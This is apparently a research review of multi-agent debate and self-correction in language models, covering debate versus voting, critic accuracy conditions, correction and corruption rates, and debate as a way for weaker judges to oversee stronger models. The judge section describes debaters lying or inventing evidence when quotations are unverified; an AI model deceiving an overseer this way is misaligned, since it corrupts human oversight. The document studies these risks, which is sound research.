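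Rerunning the affected debates with a context window of about 131,000 tokens shrank the deficit to 0.06 points, effectively a tie. The scores in the table include this correction.

They also found an error in the opposite direction. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate initially led by 3.2 points. Eight models had run with a reasoning limit of about 4,000 tokens instead of 41,000. The lower limit hurt the independent answers more, because debaters could finish early by building on a peer's answer. With the full limit, debate scored 54.3% and sampling 54.9%.

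Similar faults may remain elsewhere in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone, 70% with a vote over nine samples and 53% with debate. Voting shouldn't normally lower a strong model's score by eight points. Sampling's average lead of two points on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence against debate.

### More rounds

Most of the improvement in peer debate comes from the first exchange. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten mixed teams, counting the initial answers as round one:

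| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84.6% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

The first exchange added 2.6 points, and the next three produced no reliable further gain. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 81.0% after two rounds to 78.6% after five. Each round required three more answers, so even the early gain isn't an improvement over voting with more answers.

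*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested debate between copies of Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. When three copies debated for one to ten rounds before voting, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, though the trend was uneven and accuracy jumped at the tenth. With the number of rounds fixed at three, adding debaters slightly improved accuracy, as the sampling view predicts.

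In Du and colleagues' study, by contrast, arithmetic scores improved until about the fourth round. One possible reason is that early ChatGPT made many mistakes that could be caught on another reading. Its single answers scored 67.0% on that study's arithmetic test, while most of the models in Ferreira and colleagues' study already scored at or near 100% on theirs.

### Ways to make debate do better than break even

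The martingale theorem also suggests improving debate by giving right answers more influence than they get from the number of debaters who hold them. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which a debater that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 83%, well above the 76.9% from voting. The method needs an answer key, so it only shows how much could be gained.

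Two other versions of debate used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, debaters kept any answer that matched the majority, and in the other they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the accuracy of two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%. This closed most of the gap between debate and voting, but voting remained more accurate.

Yoa and colleagues argue that the theorem is compatible with Hu and colleagues' proof that debate can beat voting. The theorem covers similar models that share information equally, while the proof requires a seed. Yoa and colleagues' own method uses a leader to break that symmetry.

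#### Weighting answers by confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let debaters attach a confidence score to each answer. In their version of the theory, a debater adds that score, rather than 1, to the answer's weight. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises.

If the debaters in the earlier example, with weights of 3 and 2, give every right answer with a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong answer with a confidence of 0.6, the expected belief after one exchange rises from 0.6 to about 0.627. It stays at 0.6 if they are equally confident whether right or wrong. The gain therefore depends on debaters being more confident when they are right, and models are often confident in their mistakes.

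Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to state their confidence more accurately and to use the confidence of others. After training, the chance that a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one, where 50% is guessing, rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama. During the debate training, the models learned to ignore their peers and just give an answer, so the researchers had to add a reward for phrases such as "I agree" to keep them engaged with the discussion.

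Debate with trained confidence beat a majority vote on all eight reported test sets with Qwen and on seven with Llama. Some gains were tiny, such as from 90.8% to 91.0% on GSM8K with Qwen, and others were larger, such as from 29.0% to 35.2% on GPQA with Llama. But the vote used five answers and the debate used 25, so a vote over more answers might have done as well.

A vote without debate could also give more weight to confident answers, but the main comparison doesn't include such a vote. Ferreira and colleagues tried something similar, weighting each model's votes by its accuracy when working alone. For teams of three, this increased the vote's lead over debate from 1.04 to 1.35 points.

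Zhu and colleagues also tried starting debates with more varied answers, by sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most. This raised the share of Qwen's debates that started with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. Their proof that this helps assumes that debates with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed. With this change alone, Qwen's debates beat the five-answer vote on GSM8K but lost to it on MMLU, 74.3% to 76.4%.

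#### Training models to criticize

*Learning from Self-Debate* adds a private critique to the counting model. Suppose the critique contributes one unit of weight, of which 0.8 on average goes to the right answer. The debater with weights of 3 and 2 then has an expected new belief of (3 + 0.8 + 1.8)/(5 + 1 + 3), or about 0.622. The critique helps because the average share it gives to the right answer, 0.8, is higher than the debater's current belief of 0.6.

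The gains shrink as the debate continues because each round adds to the total weight, so new evidence changes the belief less. If the critique keeps the same advantage, the first exchange adds about 0.022, the second 0.015 and the third 0.012. The debaters' answers also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. Together, these effects could explain why accuracy often peaks early and then falls.

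To improve the critiques, the paper's method has a model solve a maths problem several times, then shows it two of its own solutions and rewards it for reaching the right answer. The following averages cover four maths benchmarks, with five debaters and one exchange:

| Model | Ordinary training: vote → debate | Debate training: vote → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
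| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Debate added almost nothing after ordinary training but up to 4.9 points after debate training. The 4B model's revisions from wrong to right exceeded those from right to wrong by 7.2 percentage points after debate training, compared with 2.0 after ordinary training. This is good evidence that models can learn to use one another's reasoning.

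This result is weaker evidence that trained debaters beat voting, because the vote used five answers and the debate used ten. The paper also reports votes without debate that used 32 answers on three of the benchmarks and four answers on the other. With these votes, the debate-trained 8B model averaged 65.0%, above its debate score of 61.6%. This comparison is also uneven, because on three benchmarks the votes used over three times as many answers as the debate, and the researchers scored the votes with different software. A fairer test would compare the debate with a vote over ten answers.

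The skill also transferred only partly to other subjects. After ordinary training, debate scored 1.2 points lower than voting on four benchmarks of common sense, medical knowledge and human preferences. After debate training on maths, it scored higher than voting, but by only 0.2 points in one version of the training and 0.5 in the other.

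## The view that debate helps when it repairs more answers than it breaks

Any exchange raises average accuracy if it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, as happened in Ferreira and colleagues' debates. In Choi and colleagues' counting model, the two kinds of change cancel out on average.

Counting repairs and breakages explains a debate's gain only if something measurable beforehand, such as the critic's accuracy, determines how many of each to expect. Parmar and colleagues' *debate benefit condition* is an explanation of this kind for the generator–critic form of debate. It concerns the gain over a single answer, so a debate can meet the condition and still do no better than a vote, as Ferreira and colleagues' debates often did.

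### The four outcomes for an item

The generator answers an item correctly with probability p_g, and the critic judges that answer correctly with probability p_c, its verification accuracy. When the critic catches an error, the generator finds a right replacement with probability p_r, the *repair probability*. If the generator accepts every objection, there are four possible outcomes:

| Generator's answer | Critic | Probability | Result |
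|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves | p_g × p_c | Stays right |
| Right | Objects | p_g × (1 − p_c) | Becomes wrong |
| Wrong | Objects | (1 − p_g) × p_c | Becomes right with probability p_r |
| Wrong | Approves | (1 − p_g) × (1 − p_c) | Stays wrong |

Approval changes nothing, so debate helps when the expected repairs exceed the expected damage:

(1 − p_g) × p_c × p_r > p_g × (1 − p_c)

In the earlier example of 100 answers, a critic with a verification accuracy of 70% caught 28 of the 40 errors and wrongly objected to 18 of the 60 right answers. If these were yes-or-no questions, p_r = 1, because the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. Accuracy would then rise from 60% to 70%.

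If only half of the caught errors get a right replacement, the critic repairs 14 answers and still breaks 18, so accuracy falls to 56%. A stronger generator leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to break. If the generator is right 90% of the time (p_g = 0.9) and every caught error gets a right replacement (p_r = 1), the same critic repairs 7 answers and breaks 27, so accuracy falls to 70%.

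Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − p_g) × (1 − p_c) gives a version in terms of odds:

p_c / (1 − p_c) × p_r > p_g / (1 − p_g)

A critic that is right 70% of the time has odds of about 2.3. Those odds are high enough for debate to improve on a generator with 60% accuracy, whose odds are 1.5, but not on one with 90% accuracy, whose odds are 9. If p_r is 0.5, the critic's weighted odds drop to about 1.2, which is too low for debate to improve on either generator.

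### How accurate the critic has to be

In both examples with p_r = 1, accuracy ended at 70%, the same as the critic's. This always happens when p_r = 1, because every error the critic catches becomes a right answer and every right answer it flags becomes a wrong one. The final answer is therefore right exactly when the critic judged correctly, so debate helps if the critic is more accurate than the generator.

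Parmar and colleagues at one point state this as a general rule: debate helps if and only if p_c > p_g. But it is exact only when p_r = 1. In general, the critic's accuracy has to exceed

p_g / (p_g + (1 − p_g) × p_r)

They suggest rough values for p_r of 1 for detection, 0.5 for repairing table cells and 0.2 for open-ended generation. These are the critic accuracies at which debate would break even:

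| Generator's accuracy | p_r = 1 | p_r = 0.5 | p_r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 68% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

Parmar and colleagues suggest that a model checking its own work verifies answers about as accurately as it produces them, so that repairs and damage roughly balance. But they balance only if the model corrects every error it catches (p_r = 1). If both accuracies are 80% and the model corrects a fifth of the errors it catches (p_r = 0.2), it repairs about 3 answers in 100 and breaks 16.

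Parmar and colleagues claim that p_c and p_r follow from the task. They say p_c is high when the critic can look up evidence that settles the question, as with the faulty postcode in the table-cleaning example but not the unusual surname. The repair probability, p_r, depends on how many alternatives there are to a wrong answer. If they are right, someone could estimate both, at least roughly, before running a debate and use the condition to predict whether the debate will help.

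### Assumptions and linked items

The derivation makes four stated assumptions:

- The critic checks each item independently.
- The critic's accuracy is the same for every item.
- The generator's compliance rate affects the size of the effect but not its direction.
- Correcting one item doesn't lead to corrections in others.

The condition also assumes that accepting a false alarm always turns a right answer into a wrong one. That is true for a yes-or-no question, but on an open-ended question the generator might rework the problem and reach the same answer or another acceptable one. The condition can therefore overstate how many right answers debate breaks.

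To predict the effect on a whole task, Parmar and colleagues extend the formula to k items:

change in performance ≈ k × α × [(1 − p_g) × p_c × p_r − p_g × (1 − p_c)] × (1 − ρβ)

Here α is the compliance rate. The *dependence* ρ runs from 0 for independent items to 1 for fully linked ones, and the *cascade severity* β measures how many later items one bad objection spoils. The estimated β is about zero for finding faulty cells and about 1.3 for sequences of cleaning steps.

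The last factor is meant to explain why bad criticism does more harm when items depend on one another, but as written it has the opposite effect. If the expected loss per item is 0.05, ρ = 0.5 and β = 1.3, the factor is 0.35, which shrinks the loss to less than 0.02. If ρ is 1 instead, the factor is −0.3 and the predicted loss becomes a gain. Multiplying only the damage term by (1 + ρβ) would fit the verbal explanation better. The condition for a single item doesn't depend on this part of the theory.

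### Two kinds of critic error

The condition uses p_c both for the chance of catching a wrong answer and for the chance of approving a right one, although few critics are equally good at both. With an error-detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f, the change in accuracy is

(1 − p_g) × s × p_r − p_g × f

Setting this to zero gives the *break-even accuracy*:

s × p_r / (s × p_r + f)

Debate helps a generator whose baseline accuracy is below this value and harms one whose baseline is above it.

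Two critics in the earlier example had the same verification accuracy, 70%. One flagged 70% of wrong answers (s) and 30% of right ones (f), while a more cautious one flagged 25% of wrong answers and no right ones. If every flagged wrong answer is repaired (p_r = 1), both raise the generator's accuracy from 60% to 70%. If only half are repaired (p_r = 0.5), the first critic lowers accuracy to 56%, while the cautious one raises it to 65%. At that repair rate, the break-even accuracy is 54% for the first critic and 100% for the cautious one.

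The two critics give different results because a false alarm loses a right answer, while a missed error loses only a chance of repair. If repairs always succeed, the two mistakes do equal harm, and only verification accuracy matters. Objecting less often works better when repairs often fail.

The single-number version can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. For example, suppose a generator with p_g = 0.8 is paired with a cautious critic with s = 0.25 and f = 0, on a task where p_r = 0.2. The critic's verification accuracy is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.85. With that number, the debate benefit condition predicts clear harm, with repairs of 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.034 and damage of 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. In fact the critic breaks nothing and repairs 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01 of the answers, so accuracy rises from 80% to 81%.

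The single-number version can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose that p_g = 0.5 and p_r = 0.5, and that a critic catches every error but objects to 60% of right answers. Its verification accuracy is 70%, so the single-number version predicts a gain of 2.5 percentage points, but the actual result is a loss of 5 points.

Finding an error and fixing it are also separate abilities, which is a reason to treat s and p_r separately. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The product s × p_r can't account for the Claude model's 29.1%, because it never exceeds s, which is 10.1% here. Presumably a model that reworks a problem sometimes reaches the right answer without identifying a mistake.

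### Measuring repairs and breakages

One can avoid this difficulty by recording only whether each answer was right before and after a step. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) defines the *correction rate* as the share of wrong answers that become right, and the *corruption rate* as the share of right answers that become wrong. These rates replace s × p_r and f, and the break-even accuracy is the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

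Liu and Meng independently reached the same threshold in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. They advise repeating a correction step only while the share of wrong answers it fixes, divided by the share of right answers it breaks, exceeds the odds that an answer is already right. Those odds are 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a critic that breaks more than one right answer in 19 will do net harm even if every error gets repaired.

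In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading the other's worked solutions. This setup is close to a single exchange in a peer debate.

| Model that revised | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 59% | 67.4% |
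| Mistral | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 93% | 85.2% |

Reading the weaker model's solutions lowered Llama's accuracy by over 16 points. Mistral gained about 50 points and ended up slightly above Llama's solo accuracy, though a lead of seven problems in 500 could easily be chance. The pair's average accuracy rose, so the average doesn't show that Llama would have done better alone.

Models that revise their own answers show how strongly the result depends on the baseline. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and on questions about cause and effect (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. These are three of the results:

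| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate of the larger one. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose, while the larger one lost accuracy. OLMo corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than either Llama model but gained accuracy because it rarely changed a right answer.

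However, Llama-3.1-8B's baseline is suspiciously low. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B on the same benchmark. Zhang's scoring counts an answer as wrong if the program can't read it, so debate may have repaired the format of some answers rather than their reasoning.

A change in total score doesn't show how many answers were repaired or broken. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. As Reitich points out, it could have repaired none of its nine errors and broken eight right answers, or repaired all nine and broken 17. The first pattern suggests that the model can't find its errors, and the second that it can find them but can't avoid changing right answers too. In another version of the test, the model revised only answers that were known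 to be wrong. It couldn't break any right answers, so the rise from 191 to 195 must have come from exactly four repairs.

#### How instructions and context change the rates

How often a model repairs or breaks answers depends on the procedure, and small changes to it can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues compared different ways of asking Llama3-8B to revise its GSM8K answers. When they just repeated the question, the model corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers and kept 91.7% of its right ones. When the prompt encouraged it to look for errors, it corrected slightly more of its wrong answers (47.9%) but kept only 77.7% of its right ones. This lowered the break-even accuracy from 84% to 68%, below the model's baseline of 71.0%, so revision went from raising accuracy to lowering it.

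A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect. The model kept 93.5% of its right answers but corrected only 32.9% of its wrong ones. Zhang also compared five prompts, using 11 models on BoolQ. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased the number of broken answers more than the number of repaired ones, and all five prompts lowered average accuracy.

Training can improve both rates at once. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on examples in which it had to keep a right answer or replace a wrong one. When revising its BoolQ answers, the model kept 83.7% of the right ones, compared with 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and corrected 57.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 42.8%. Its accuracy after revision was 74.0%, compared with 63.8%.

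Material from another model can raise the corruption rate too. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it saw only the program and 100 when it also saw a contribution from Mistral. The experiment doesn't show whether Mistral's contribution would have helped repair failing programs.

#### Using the rates to forecast

The formula for the change in accuracy is true by definition for answers already scored before and after revision, but whether the rates can predict the outcome on new questions has to be tested. Reitich estimated the rates from two batches of arithmetic problems, then used them with the baseline accuracy on a third batch to predict its accuracy after revision.

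When Mistral read Llama's solutions, the average error was 0.8 points if the third batch kept the same mix of difficulty. The average error rose to 7.1 points when Reitich reweighted that batch to a single difficulty level. Using a separate rate for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

Even rough forecasts can be useful. When Llama read Mistral's solutions, the estimated rates implied a loss of accuracy at every level of complexity. Skipping the exchange based on this forecast kept average accuracy at 84.9%, while using it throughout would have reduced accuracy to 64.9%. GSM8K has no ready-made levels of complexity, and features such as question length did little to separate the cases where a second step would help from those where it would hurt.

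### Repeated correction

If the rates stay the same from one round to the next, they also determine where a long series of corrections ends up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use two measures from their earlier study. The *confidence level*, CL, is the chance that a right answer stays right. The *critique score*, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Accuracy after round t is then

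A_t = CL × A_(t−1) + CS × (1 − A_(t−1))

Repeating this step gives

A_t = L − (CL − CS)^t × (L − A_0), where L = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

A_0 is the baseline accuracy and L is the limit. Models are normally more likely to end with a right answer if they start with one, so CL − CS lies between 0 and 1. Its powers therefore shrink towards zero, and accuracy approaches L from whichever side it started.

For a critic and a fully compliant generator, CS = s × p_r and CL = 1 − f. Substituting these into the limit gives s × p_r / (s × p_r + f), which is the break-even accuracy because accuracy stops changing only when repairs and breakages balance. The generator's accuracy rises towards this value if it starts below it and falls towards it if it starts above.

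Take the critic that catches 70% of errors and objects to 30% of right answers, on a task where half of the attempted repairs succeed. The limit is about 54%, and generators of different strengths soon become almost equally accurate:

| Baseline accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.5% | 50.9% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| 90% | 66.5% | 58.3% | 55.4% |

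In Yang and colleagues' first study, one round of revision raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.0% to 78.1%, closer to the limit of about 84% that its rates of repairing and breaking answers imply. GPT-4 Turbo started above its limit of about 88%, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

#### How well the theory fits

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated CL and CS from one round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested only some of the 64 possible combinations of eight models and eight benchmarks. They reported that the predicted curves were close to the measured ones and that accuracy approached the limit without passing it. They compared the curves by eye and gave no measure of error.

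The close match between the predicted and measured curves is only moderate evidence for the theory. The rates come from the first round, so the prediction for that round is bound to be nearly right, and many other theories would also predict a change that levels off within five rounds. In a second, more demanding test, the researchers gave Llama3-8B initial answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, as the theory predicts. Accuracy also fell towards a lower limit on GSM8K when they prompted the model with "Are you sure?", which often makes models abandon right answers.

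The weakest assumption is that the rates stay constant. Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 questions right and debate never breaks a right answer. Of the 40 errors, 20 have an 80% chance of being repaired in each round, and the other 20 can't be repaired. The first round repairs 16 errors, or 40%, so the theory predicts that the second round will repair another 9.6 and that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. But only four repairable errors remain, so the second round repairs about three, and accuracy never passes 80%.

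Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's rates stayed nearly constant across rounds. But *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studied GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repeatedly repaired their own programs, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task, and average rates are misleading when it does.

Reitich found a similar problem with two different steps in a row. Mistral revised its answers after reading Llama's solutions, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the results and replaced the answers it judged wrong. Forecasts that combined the average rates for the two steps were too high by 12 points for pairs of linear equations and 11 points for the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these overestimates to about 2 and 6 points.

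Debate may fit even less well with the assumption that the chances of repairing or breaking an answer stay the same from round to round. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model received only its latest answer in each round. Debaters usually reread a growing transcript, so an objection that failed in the first round may be less likely to succeed in the third, and a critic that keeps repeating a mistaken objection may eventually win.

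### Why selective compliance matters

So far the generator has accepted every objection. If it accepts only a share α of them, whether they are justified or not, the numbers of repairs and breakages both shrink by the same factor. In the condition, α appears on both sides and cancels out:

(1 − p_g) × s × α × p_r > p_g × f × α

In the earlier example, the generator is right 60% of the time, and the critic catches 70% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 30% and p_r = 0.5. If the generator complies with every objection, it repairs 14 answers and breaks 18 per 100. If it ignores half of the objections at random, it repairs 7 and breaks 9, which reduces the net loss from 4 answers to 2. Over many rounds, lower compliance makes accuracy approach the same limit more slowly.

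The result changes if the generator can tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of the justified objections and 40% of the unjustified ones. There are then 12.6 repairs and 7.2 breakages, and accuracy rises from 60% to about 65%. The break-even accuracy goes up from 54% to 72%, although the critic is no better than before. With different compliance rates a_w for objections to wrong answers and a_r for objections to right ones, it is

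a_w × s × p_r / (a_w × s × p_r + a_r × f)

Parmar and colleagues expected that a generator told to demand evidence would accept fewer objections of every kind. But they concluded from their results that it mainly rejected unsupported objections, which has much the same effect as improving the critic.

Another way to be selective is to decide in advance which answers to reconsider. Zhang trained small classifiers, called *gates*, to decide this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the gate chose raised it to 86.0%.

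But a gate can also block good revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause when it revised every answer, but with its gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on different questions from those used to tune it.

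## The view that debate helps by informing a judge

A debate can be useful even if it never changes an answer. A judge who would have accepted a wrong answer may reject it after reading the critic's objection, even without a right answer to replace it. On this view, debate is worth having when it helps a judge weaker than the debaters make better decisions. The critic must know something that the judge doesn't know but can use.

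Suppose a judge has to label 100 answers as right or wrong. Alone, it labels 70 correctly. A critic labels 80 correctly, including 20 that the judge gets wrong. Only the judge labels another 10 correctly, and both mislabel the remaining 10. If the judge always adopts the critic's verdict, it goes from 70 correct labels to 80, so its gain is the difference between the critic's accuracy and its own. If the critic were less accurate than the judge, the judge would lose accuracy by adopting its verdicts.

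A judge that can tell good objections from bad ones might do better still. If it sides with the critic on 18 of the 20 answers where only the critic is right, and on 4 of the 10 where only the critic is wrong, it labels 60 + 18 + 6 = 84 answers correctly.

### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

People played all the roles in the earliest of these experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Kenton and colleagues report that one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In the 2023 study that introduced consultancy, the judge could not see the text. Debates between skilled people led to more accurate judgments than consultancy did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help.

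Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters. The judges again couldn't see the story, and debate improved the accuracy of both people and models:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Most of the useful information seems to have been in the quotations. The AI judge did much better when it saw only verified quotations than when it also saw the debaters' arguments. It did worse with arguments but no quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When people chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

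AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. Human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

The judge still benefited from hearing an opponent. Khan and colleagues made debaters and consultants more persuasive through *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and another model picks the most convincing. The judge became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, but in a debate the opponent can quote that passage.

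All of this depended on a tool that confirmed which quotations were real. The researchers point out that without such a tool, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a text is an artificial way to make a judge weaker. A person supervising a very capable model may have the same documents it has and still fail to follow its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested nine tasks, hiding an article from the judge in three and nothing in the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images.

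In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and four different models were judges. On the text tasks, debate compared with the judge answering alone as follows:

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped, every judge did better still when it could simply read the article.

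The gains were smaller partly because the judge's starting point was higher. A judge who can't see the story has to guess, so almost any true quotation helps. If the judge can see the whole question, it already has every fact a quotation could supply, and the debaters can add only reasoning.

Reasoning is also harder to check than a quotation. A tool can confirm that a sentence occurs in a story, but to confirm a step in a proof, the judge has to reason, which it does less well than the debaters. A further test fits this explanation, since the debaters' strength made less difference to the judge's accuracy on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

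Kenton and colleagues suggest another possible cause: models are unfamiliar with judging debates because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference to accuracy or lowered it. The researchers suspect that judges who did their own reasoning attended less to the debaters' better reasoning.

Debate beat standard consultancy on every kind of task. In open consultancy, judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, and were no more accurate overall.

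Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always accepts its answers is right 84 times but catches no errors. A judge who also reads an opponent's case might reject 8 of the 16 wrong answers and 12 of the 84 right ones. That judge is right only 80 times but catches half of the errors. Which judge is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

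### Letting the critic agree

If an opponent has to object to everything, some of its objections will be false. Elasky and Nakasako tried removing that requirement in February 2026. In their main setup, two models each proposed an answer to a coding problem or a visual puzzle and then argued. The judge could accept both answers, one, or neither.

Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. On coding problems where both GPT-5 debaters were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time with double consultancy and 11% with debate. The researchers attribute this to the judge taking a confident argument between two models as a sign that one of them must be right. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw the proposed answers without any arguments.

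Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, got better results with a single answer and a critic. The procedure has four steps:

1. The generator writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree.
3. Both make two speeches, without seeing what the other is writing in the same round.
4. The judge, which can see the problem, the solution and the speeches, decides whether the solution is right.

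The researchers used open consultancy as the baseline and scored the judge by macro-F1 on 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

The same model played the generator and the critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved alone, the gain from debate over consultancy, and how often the judge worked something out for itself instead of relying on the speeches:

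| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +0.140 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +0.140 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +0.157 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +0.014 | 82% → 31% |
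| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.002 | 67% → 53% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. The first fell to +0.073 when the judge had a simpler prompt.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. A critic could point to a test input on which a program failed, or to a part of a puzzle that the proposed rule didn't explain. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception because it was too reluctant to accept answers when it judged alone, and most of its changed verdicts corrected that mistake.

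#### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues found that the best predictor of which pairs benefit was the *critic–judge gap*, which is the critic's macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of a judge that sees only the problem and the answer. The gap was clearly positive for the three pairs that gained, about zero for the weaker Qwen pair and slightly negative for gpt-oss. Whether a critic was better at checking answers than at producing them did not predict which pairs benefited, because every critic was better at checking.

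In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 0.03 of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge adopted the critic's verdicts. Someone who trusted the critic could have skipped the judge and used the critic's verdict. The judge is useful only if the critic might be dishonest or badly mistaken, and these experiments didn't include critics that tried to deceive.

The researchers argue that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check, because a gap alone isn't enough. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic was present, and mostly summarized what the critic had written. These findings are less certain than the scores because they come from reviews of correct verdicts in samples of the coding transcripts.

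Checking also didn't protect judges from bad criticism. The judge in the stronger Qwen pair almost always checked, but its recall still fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably came from harder questions, which critics tend to get wrong. Even so, the judge seems to have followed the critic more than you would expect from its checking rate.

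#### One critique is enough

A judge that read only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as one that read the whole debate. In the three successful pairs, the two judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Rebuttals therefore required more computation without changing the result. Extra rounds had a similar effect in Khan and colleagues' debates.

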